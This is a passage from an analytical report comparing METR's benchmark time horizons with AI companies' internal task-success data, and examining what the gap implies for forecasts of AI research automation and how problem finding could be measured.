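Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal results with forecasts based on METR's chart. He found that the benchmark-based 80% horizons were far longer than the ones he derived from the companies' own data.

Each of his ratios is a METR-style horizon divided by the length of task at which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time. Naam estimates the METR-style horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. This kind of conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to work out how the two scales correspond, then estimates a horizon for a model that METR hasn't measured. Naam also made the comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

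| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores, matched to the companies' models | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Naam puts the horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about nine minutes for Google. If he used the same internal horizons throughout, the ratio of 33 is between a benchmark-based estimate of about 6.6 hours and OpenAI's 12 minutes. OpenAI's success rates imply 16 minutes, which is close to his 12, so his figure for OpenAI looks reasonable.

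However, the size of the gap depends on the success threshold. In METR's original study, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so 6.6 hours at 80% would correspond to about 26 to 40 hours at 50%. OpenAI's success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The ratio between the two 50% horizons would then be 12 to 18, about half the ratio at 80%.

Errors in the data also affect the 80% figure more. Suppose the classifier mislabels one task in ten. An agent that never failed would score 90%, and one that succeeded 87.5% of the time would score 80%. Poor estimates of human time have a similar effect, because they put some long tasks among the short ones and make agents look less reliable on short tasks than they are. METR's horizons also use some estimated times, but people have timed many of its tasks, and programs score the results.

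Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. The rates for March and October also suggest a widening gap at 80%. At 50%, though, the internal horizon seems to have grown almost as fast as METR's, so the gap may be widening mainly in reliability.

### Three objections

Naam lists three objections in an addendum: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some tasks people delegate may be impossible.

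A direct METR measurement gives some idea of how much the gap depends on ECI. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours, which would make its 80% horizon two to three hours. That is 10 to 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, although OpenAI's staff were using much newer models by October. At the low end of METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6, the ratio would be four to seven. A different measure could therefore shrink the gap a good deal, but probably wouldn't close it.

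A lead for Anthropic can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched those to the models that OpenAI and Google had. It could help explain why the ratios for the best models on 1 September are about four times larger. Without data as detailed as OpenAI's, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its agents show the same gap. Naam acknowledges this limit to his reply to the objection when he criticises Anthropic for not publishing such data.

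Anthropic publishes a different figure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure can't be converted into a time horizon because it is a share of all the work, not a success rate on the tasks Claude attempted. METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't provide the missing measurement either, because it measured gains on clearly defined tasks.

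Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for an 80% horizon. METR checks that its tasks are possible, but people don't usually check before asking an agent for help. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or for an analysis of data that no longer exists. If a quarter of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

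If a smaller share of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two bands, say a fifth, had been impossible in October, agents would have completed 57.5% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and about 44% of the possible four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting the curve to those rates gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. Impossible tasks would then explain a factor of nearly three, but most of the 33-fold gap would remain. We can't tell whether a fifth is too high unless OpenAI reports what share of the failed tasks a person could have completed.

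### Whose hours?

The question of whose time the estimates measure could matter more than any of these objections. METR's human baselines come from people who are new to the project. OpenAI describes its measure as the estimated time a human would take, which could mean the time of a researcher who already knows the code.

On four small changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is how long an insider would take, an outsider might need 76 to 105 minutes for the same work. The benchmark-based estimate of 6.6 hours is 33 times OpenAI's figure, but it would be only four or five times the outsider's time.

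The calculation shows that the two horizons may not be in the same unit, but it rests on only four changes to one organisation's software. Some delegated tasks also need hardly any background knowledge, and the AI model that estimates the times may be estimating them for someone unfamiliar with the work. Naam is right that forecasters shouldn't read METR's hours as the hours of a company's own staff, but we can't use his ratio to judge how much worse agents are at real work until we know whose hours OpenAI is counting.

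### What else could explain the gap

Missing context probably explains some of what remains. An agent may not have access to what a colleague knows about the team's earlier work, or may not know where to look. This hurts its performance much less on METR's self-contained tasks.

The request itself may also leave out part of the framing. When researchers deleted the goal from benchmark tasks, agents' success fell by about half. A drop that large would take a success rate of 92% down to OpenAI's 46%, though the researchers had chosen tasks where a missing detail was likely to matter. Of all the explanations, this one is closest to problem finding. But the agent is still only completing a framing that a person began, and the missing detail may be something only that person knows.

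The standards for real work also differ from those of benchmarks. A colleague may reject code that passes a benchmark's tests if it is slow, hard to maintain or likely to break something else. These demands may partly explain the low success rate for serving code, where a fault can affect everyone who uses the model. The experts who rejected the research agents' papers applied this kind of standard.

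People may also be delegating harder work as the models improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for running coding agents, and found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives the share as 25.6%, so it must have been about 3% in January. A model estimated these task lengths too, from a random sample of 0.1% of users.

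A shift to longer tasks wouldn't by itself lower OpenAI's success rates, because the company reports the rate for each task length separately. The rate at a given length would fall only if tasks of that length became harder in some other way, for example because researchers started handing over three-hour jobs with vaguer goals. Johnston and colleagues' figures make this plausible but don't show it.

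Researchers have good reason to delegate tasks that an agent will probably fail. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an agent's work, and a success saves three hours. Delegating then saves time on average if the agent has more than about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding. A researcher who reasons like this will keep adding harder tasks as the agent improves, so the success rate may stay low however capable the agent becomes. OpenAI's staff do find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them.

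A company that keeps records of its agents' sessions could separate most of these causes with fairly simple comparisons.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Missing context | The same requests with and without access to the team's notes and messages |
| Thin descriptions | The original request and a version in which its author spells out the goal, limits and test of success |
| Strict standards | A test program's verdict on the finished work and the verdict of a colleague who doesn't know who did it |
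| Impossible tasks | Agents' failures and people's attempts at a random sample of the same tasks |
| Insiders' hours | The times of staff who know the project and of equally skilled people who don't |
| Harder delegated work | Old and new models on one fixed set of requests |

To make the last comparison, OpenAI could give its October agents the two-to-four-hour requests that researchers made in March, with the code and files restored to their state at the time. If the agents completed 60% of them, compared with 46% of October's requests, that would mean requests of this length had become harder. If they completed only 35%, that would mean researchers had become better at choosing tasks that agents can do, which would explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%.

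## What does the omission do to forecasts of AI autonomy?

Forecasters turn time horizons into dates with a short calculation. They take the best models' present horizon, choose a task length that stands for the job they care about, and count the doublings between the two:

months to wait = doubling time × log2(target length / present horizon)

Cotra extended the trend in this way in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. By early March, METR's estimate for the newest model was already about 12 hours.

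Her forecast covered only the time horizon. Forecasters of autonomy also assume, for example, that an AI with a one-month horizon can do a month-long project. But a month-long project often doesn't come with the problem already defined, as METR's tasks do, so the forecaster has to set a target horizon longer than the project.

### If the gap stays the same

Suppose AI systems' time horizon is k times shorter on work where nobody has defined the problem than on METR's tasks. The horizon METR measures must then reach k times a project's length before an AI system can do that project on its own. If k is constant, this takes an extra log2(k) doubling times, however long the project is. The table gives the delay in months.

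| k | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 23 |
| 33 | 18 | 20 | 35 |
| 100 | 24 | 27 | 47 |

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The ratio of 33 is Naam's figure for OpenAI's delegated tasks and is only an illustration here.

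The delay isn't very sensitive to k. A forecaster who guesses that k is 10 when it is actually 100 will misjudge the delay by about a year at the fastest of these rates.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates a much smaller gap for delegated work. It puts horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at one-half to one-third of those on METR's suite, which would delay a forecast by only four to six months at the present doubling time. But for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, it estimates a horizon about 20 times longer than METR's. The horizon would therefore vary 40- to 60-fold between kinds of work that people have already delegated, without counting work that nobody has assigned.

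### If the gap grows

In "Where's my ten minute AGI?", an early response to METR's study, Epoch AI asked why AI hadn't automated most short tasks if it could already do hour-long ones. It gave three reasons. First, horizons depend heavily on the field, so the same method applied to chess would have given early-1990s computers horizons of hours or days. Second, many jobs need far better than 50% reliability. Third, real tasks come with context that is hard to separate out.

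Email is an example of the last of these. A model can write a polite answer to a job offer in seconds, but someone has to decide what the reply should achieve, and that depends on facts the model may not have, such as whether the recipient wants the job and when she is free to talk. The essay also argues that a machine able to do every one-second task could not necessarily do everything, even if any job consists of such tasks, because splitting up a job creates new problems of context. In this report's terms, dividing a job is part of framing it.

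Epoch AI concluded that METR's doubling time was more informative than the horizon itself. That conclusion is sensible if k, the ratio of METR's horizon to the horizon on unframed work, is constant. But if horizons on unframed work double more slowly, k grows every month, and METR's doubling time is the wrong one for forecasting autonomy on that work.

Redwood Research thinks that AI systems have poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than general skill at agentic work. One explanation it offers is that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, which it estimates has progressed two or three times more slowly than AI overall.

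The figures below illustrate the effect, assuming that today's best horizon is roughly 70 hours and that k is now 8. They are in months from now. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Length of project | Framed, doubling every 4 months | Unframed, k stays at 8 | Unframed, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 19 | 31 | 63 |
| Ten working years | 33 | 45 | 89 |

If k is constant, the delay is 12 months for both projects. With the slower doubling time, it is 43 months for the first project and 57 for the second, and it would be longer for a bigger project. By the time the framed horizon reached a year, k would have grown from 8 to about 43.

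The few measurements available don't show such a split. Success rates on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's original suite rose at a similar pace, and Redwood Research didn't see the gap on companies' internal tasks growing quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, going from 26% to 76% takes between three and four doublings of the horizon, while the trend on METR's chart would give one and a half over the same period. The curve may be steeper for tasks this similar, which would mean fewer doublings. Still, these results suggest that agents are getting better at filling in incomplete task descriptions at least as fast as at everything else. They don't measure how well agents notice problems or choose which to work on,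 because someone assigned each task.

### The list of gaps behind *AI 2027*

Forecasters have known about this problem from the start. In *Timelines Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", a system that does all the coding in AI research far faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not having ideas or setting priorities. They expected such a system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they didn't require it.

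One of their methods extended METR's trend. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but ten years on METR-style tasks timed in METR's way. In effect he set k at 20, although that number covers every difference between the two kinds of task, including how good the timed humans were. At his median doubling time of 4.5 months, a factor of 20 adds 19 months.

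The omission adds much less time if growth speeds up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, because someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Starting from the 15-minute horizon in their forecast, the factor of 20 would then add about five months instead of 19. Forecasters who expect such growth can therefore agree that k is large without worrying about it.

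The other method started from the point where AI systems would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, and listed what would still be missing. The figures are median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, still with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
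| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| **No tests provided, and only a vague description** | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The third row is the closest to framing, and it makes up 14% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 25% of FutureSearch's. If the doubling time is 4.5 months, these delays correspond to a k of about 2.5, 1.6 and 17, respectively.

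Nikola Jurkovic based his estimate partly on METR's messiness ratings. He found that models reached the same success rate on messier tasks about 15 months later than on cleaner ones for tasks under an hour, and seven months later for longer tasks. FutureSearch pointed out that agents on RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so taking the score away should hurt agents more. Lifland relied on a chain of guesses, and his 80% interval ran from less than a month to almost four years. He thought the step to vaguer tasks might be easy, but also that he might be underestimating work that is hard to describe as tasks at all.

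### Research taste as a separate skill

The same group, the AI Futures Project, later stopped treating judgement as extra months at the end of its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has separate parts for coding and for *research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Coding agents let a company run more experiments, and taste determines how much it gains from each. The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before then.

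That model still used METR's horizons to date the coding milestone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the model's assumption about how much easier or harder successive doublings become could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model avoids this assumption but doesn't separate taste from software engineering, so it can't show what happens if taste lags.

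By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to start their forecasts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, rather than from horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that nobody knew which horizon the coding milestone required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought that an uplift of 20 would correspond to full automation of coding. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Uplift has an advantage over horizons here because it covers engineers' real work, and any time they spend framing that work holds the figure down.

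Their overall medians for the coding milestone were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather have only its AI researchers than only human ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. A researcher's job includes choosing research questions, so this milestone includes much of the problem finding that the superhuman coder milestone left out. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

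Several of their calculations depend directly on research taste. Extending the trend in taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of the present speed-up, gives February 2027, partly because AI systems in those cases usually have more taste already. In the median case, AI systems had matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the two rejected papers that research agents wrote in Kirgis and colleagues' test, though those agents ran on an older model.

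In a variant of the AI Futures model, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, split taste into two skills. One is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which a company can check by running the large one. The other is judging whether the quantity being improved reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check and resembles choosing the test of success for a problem. If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the original model, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, it arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured either rate well enough to choose between the two dates.

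### How a small share of the work can limit the whole

A forecaster may be less interested in when AI can do a whole job than in how much it speeds the job up. Leaving out problem finding matters here too, because the part that doesn't speed up takes a growing share of the remaining time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/g)

Suppose that choosing and framing problems takes 20% of a researcher's time, and that AI leaves this part at its old pace but makes everything else ten times faster. The other 80% shrinks to 8%, so the work takes 28% as long as before, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if everything else took no time, the speed-up would be five.

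| Share that stays at its old pace | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At the garden-tool shop, an infinitely fast programmer would save only 4% of the time.

Nobody has measured what share of AI research goes to choosing and framing problems, so the 20% is only an example. People's own accounts suggest that some work speeds up less than the rest. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools had made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. If the formula explained the whole difference, between 25% and 57% of their work would have stayed at its old pace. Another explanation is that fast tools lead people to take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR also had some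 doubts about the size of the reported gains.

Kwa (2026) looked at the amount of code instead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa estimated a smaller increase in researchers' effective output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled it. Others at METR disagreed.

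### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether such a bottleneck is holding AI research back is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

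The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

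The assessment's scores come from well-specified tasks, so they don't show whether the new models are better at finding problems. But Anthropic's researchers had to do the whole job to build those models, including choosing what to try and framing the problems, and the company's pace still doubled. On the other hand, a company that wants better results on well-specified tasks has a clear goal and quick feedback, so its research may need less framing than most.

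Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew a much stronger conclusion about the researchers themselves. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the removed evidence. Her argument has four steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double overall progress. She uses a range of two to three times.
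2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, and the number of experiments doesn't change, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same pace needs more labour as time goes on.
4. After several months of this, AI may have to be speeding up researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

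Cotra's tenfold speedup covers everything a researcher does, including thinking and reading. If a fifth of that work still went at its old pace, the overall speedup could not exceed fivefold. Either choosing and framing problems takes less than a tenth of researchers' time, or AI is speeding that up as well, or the tenfold figure is too high.

The last of these is quite possible, since small changes to her second step make a large difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in computing power for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration. METR had ruled out a different explanation, faster growth in *training* compute. In Cotra's model, if a company ran twice as many experiments as it otherwise would, it would need only twice the labour to double its output, instead of four times. METR's doubling is well below the limit of five,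 so it is compatible with even a fairly tight bottleneck in problem finding, while Cotra's tenfold gain is not.

Tadepalli adds that the assessment covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress in other fields often think the main obstacle there is getting data on fuzzier tasks, and faster AI research at one company doesn't show whether they're right. The speed-up also isn't universal, since Google had reported no significant acceleration from its own agents a month earlier.

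### Can anyone get round the bottleneck?

People could keep supplying the framing, which takes little of their time for large, well-defined projects. Redwood Research reports that agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two software projects. The initial guidance took one to two hours to write, and much of it was reusable. Two hours is 0.4% of three working months, so the formula would limit the speed-up to 250-fold.

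However, Redwood Research had picked both projects because they were easy to check. The agents also needed occasional reminders about which measures mattered most and when to keep going. On a harder task, improving an AI method that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Their main difficulties were finding good ideas, deciding which to investigate and dividing their effort between them. Two hours of instructions at the start won't fix these, because a person would have to keep stepping in as results came back. A company may be very productive with this arrangement, but its AI wouldn't have the autonomy that the forecasts are about.

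If solving problems is cheap, an agent could also make up for choosing them poorly by trying many. If one in ten of its research questions is worth pursuing, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one good question. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents could each spend up to $3,000, so 20 attempts with that budget would cost at most $60,000. Redwood Research suspects that much of today's progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed up progress a lot.

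Someone then has to pick out the good results. Suppose a reviewer recognises every good project and wrongly approves one bad project in ten. On average, two of the 20 projects will be good, and the reviewer will approve both plus 1.8 bad ones, so nearly half of the approved projects will be worthless. The attempts also may not be independent. In the office test, copies of a model mostly found the same obvious problems. Trying many candidates works best when each can be tested quickly. The shop could repair 20 possible faults in an afternoon, but it would still wait weeks to see whether orders recovered, and it wouldn't know which repair had helped. The equivalent in AI research is a large training run, which is expensive.

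Models may also get better at finding problems through training, which would shrink k. Lifland and colleagues cite early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste, measured on tasks with checkable answers. Training should work best on such tasks, because a company can reward the choices that turn out well. That is harder when a result takes months or when people disagree about what counts as a good result.

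Redwood Research also doubts that taste currently transfers well from one field to another. Psychologists found something similar when chemists tried to frame a problem about Soviet farming. If taste keeps transferring poorly, k will shrink at different times in different fields. AI companies know which of their past experiments succeeded and could train models on those records. A shop that is losing customers has few comparable cases to learn from, so a forecast date that is right for AI research could be years too early for the shop.

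## How could problem finding be measured?

The forecasts depend on k, the ratio between AI systems' horizon on framed tasks and their horizon on work that nobody has framed. So far k is mostly a guess. To measure it, researchers would have to score agents on unframed work, but scoring requires a standard of success, and whoever sets that standard has done part of the framing. For example, if researchers give an agent the garden-tool shop's records and pass it only if it finds the postcode fault, they have already decided which fault matters.

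Even framed tasks are hard to score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions: only an agent with the ability being tested should be able to succeed, and the grading should pass an agent only if it has succeeded. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests were deliberately impossible and the grader accepted an empty reply. A test of problem finding could easily have the same flaw, since it should include cases where nothing needs doing. Automated grading can also pass work that the owners don't want. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

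In each of these four designs, researchers either hide the standard from the agent or leave it to other people or to later events.

| Test | What the agent receives | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| One job at three levels of framing | A full specification, only a goal, or only an area | A test that the designers wrote beforehand |
| Rediscovery | A field's literature up to a certain date | What researchers went on to study |
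| Grading, then execution | A field, with a free choice of question | Experts' ratings, then results |
| Working beside a real project | The team's records up to each decision | The team's own choices |

### One job at three levels of framing

The most direct way to estimate k is to take a set of real jobs and write three versions of each. For the shop, they might be:

- *Full specification:* make the address form accept every valid postcode on a phone without breaking anything else, and test it on these 200 addresses.
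- *Goal only:* customers on phones are leaving before they pay, so get them through the checkout.
- *Area only:* here are the site's code and the sales records, so find whatever is costing the shop most and fix it.

Every version of a job uses the same files. Researchers assign people and fresh agent sessions to versions at random. Nobody sees two versions of the same job, because a person who has read about the postcodes in one version would still know about them in another. Researchers then fit a separate success curve to each version.

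Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is eight hours with both the specification and the goal, four hours with only the goal, and one hour with neither. Removing the specification shortens the horizon by one doubling, and removing the goal shortens it by two more. The loss from removing all the framing is therefore log2(8/1), or three doublings, and k is 8.

This works only if researchers have timed people on every version, because people slow down too. Suppose people take twice as long when given only a goal and four times as long when given only an area.

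| Version | Human time for the same job | Agent's horizon, in human time for that version | Agent's horizon, in human time for the full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Goal only | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Area only | 4 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

If researchers had timed people only on the full specification, the horizon would seem to fall from eight hours to 15 minutes, which is five halvings. Two of those come from the extra time that anyone would need, and the other three come from the agent's weakness compared with people.

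Researchers would also have to count failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks they were making no progress on, and that most attempts had an effective limit of eight hours. Suppose ten people try the area-only version, two find the fault after one hour, and eight give up after four hours. The average successful time is one hour, but the group spent 34 hours in total, or 17 hours per success. They should report both figures, along with the share of people who succeeded.

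*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) partly tested this design. It gave AI models and human experts eight research problems in AI, with a separate agent to write all the code, and compared how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts. Four of the problems were also run without telling the model the scoring method. Without it, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

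With four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the version without the scoring rule. If they would also have needed twice the computing time, Opus 5.0's performance relative to theirs would not have dropped. The two models lost similar proportions, which is weak evidence that k isn't growing, at least for this one piece of framing.

The main expense of the full design would be the people. Thirty jobs in three versions, with three people on each version, make 270 attempts. At eight hours per attempt and $100 an hour, that comes to $216,000. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of $9,123 per attempt on their experts, and at that rate the total would be about $2.5 million. The same number of runs by Opus 5.5, at their average of $282, would cost about $76,000.

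The design's main flaw is that the area-only version is hard to grade, because an agent might leave the postcodes alone and fix a slow payment page that was losing nearly as many orders. The designers could build a simulated shop with a dozen faults and score the agent by the orders it recovers, but they would then have decided how many orders each fault loses. They have also told the agent that there is something to find. Of the four designs, this one does the least to avoid the basic difficulty, because the designers still frame the problem and only hide that framing from the agent, but it is also the only one that produces a horizon.

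### What METR gained by fixing the task

METR has recently moved towards more framing in its studies of how much AI speeds people up. In an earlier experiment, software developers brought their own tasks and had to do some of the work without AI for comparison. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that more and more developers refused to take part on those terms, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't record their time reliably. Some developers also told METR that when they had agents, they chose different kinds of task that suited AI.

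METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids much of this. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't pick a task that suited the model, so the difference between the groups is easy to interpret.

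By fixing the task, METR gave up any information about how people choose what to work on. All the participants knew that the program was worth speeding up, so the pilot can't show whether Fable 5 would help a researcher see that a different change would save more. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work, and shows that these effects can differ substantially. A fixed task measures only the effect on that task.

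Fixed problems may also give little reason to think of something new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions and all of the experts', and found that none had a component missing from the existing literature.

METR could keep the random assignment but give participants back some choice over what to work on. It might give them a whole training system and eight hours to save as much money as they can. If Fable 5's advantage were larger there than on the single program, that would suggest it also helps people choose problems. METR would still set the standard, but money saved is a much looser one than the running time of a single program.

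### Rediscovering a question

In a rediscovery test, an agent is shown the state of a field on a certain date and proposes questions. Researchers then check whether any of these match questions that later proved important. The researchers don't have to judge importance themselves, because people in the field have already done so.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a broad version of this in four areas of computer science. Their agents could search between 30,000 and 95,000 papers per area, none later than 2025. An AI judge compared the agents' proposals with papers published in 2026. On ideas, the proposals matched the 2026 papers about 18% as well as those papers matched each other. On the earlier work they cited, the figure was about 26%.

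Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents have less trouble knowing what to work on than working out how to do it. Their figures only partly support this, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on approaches than on problems but did poorly on both. Its proposals covered most of the human papers' broad tasks and methods in the area where they checked. But its proposals matched the specific problem of only 1 to 3.5% of the human papers, while 19 to 28% of those papers shared a problem with another human paper.

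Leakage is the obvious risk, because a model may have been trained on text about the discovery. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and could have been trained on some of the papers. The other two could not have been, yet they matched more ideas (26% of the human level, against 14% for the four), so leakage doesn't seem to have inflated these results much. It is harder to rule out for the newest models, because few discoveries are both recent enough to come after the models' training and old enough for people to know that they mattered.

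Hindsight can also affect a test in subtler ways. If researchers show an agent only the culture dish that turned out to matter and ask what is interesting about it, they have already done the noticing that Fleming had to do himself. The agent should get that dish along with the thousands that led nowhere, and lose marks for false alarms. It should also have a limited number of guesses, because a long enough list of questions will eventually include a good one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, allowed five ranked ideas in each of 624 trials. Even with that limit, the older Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1. They also made broader forecasts, which may be easier to match.

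Matching a human idea doesn't prove that a proposal is good, either. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas in the test by Zhong and colleagues, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. A good question that nobody took up also counts as a miss. The reviewers found few signs of such missed opportunities, because they expected the unmatched proposals to succeed less often than the matched ones. But they correctly suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of the proposals, so the reviewing was only nominally blind.

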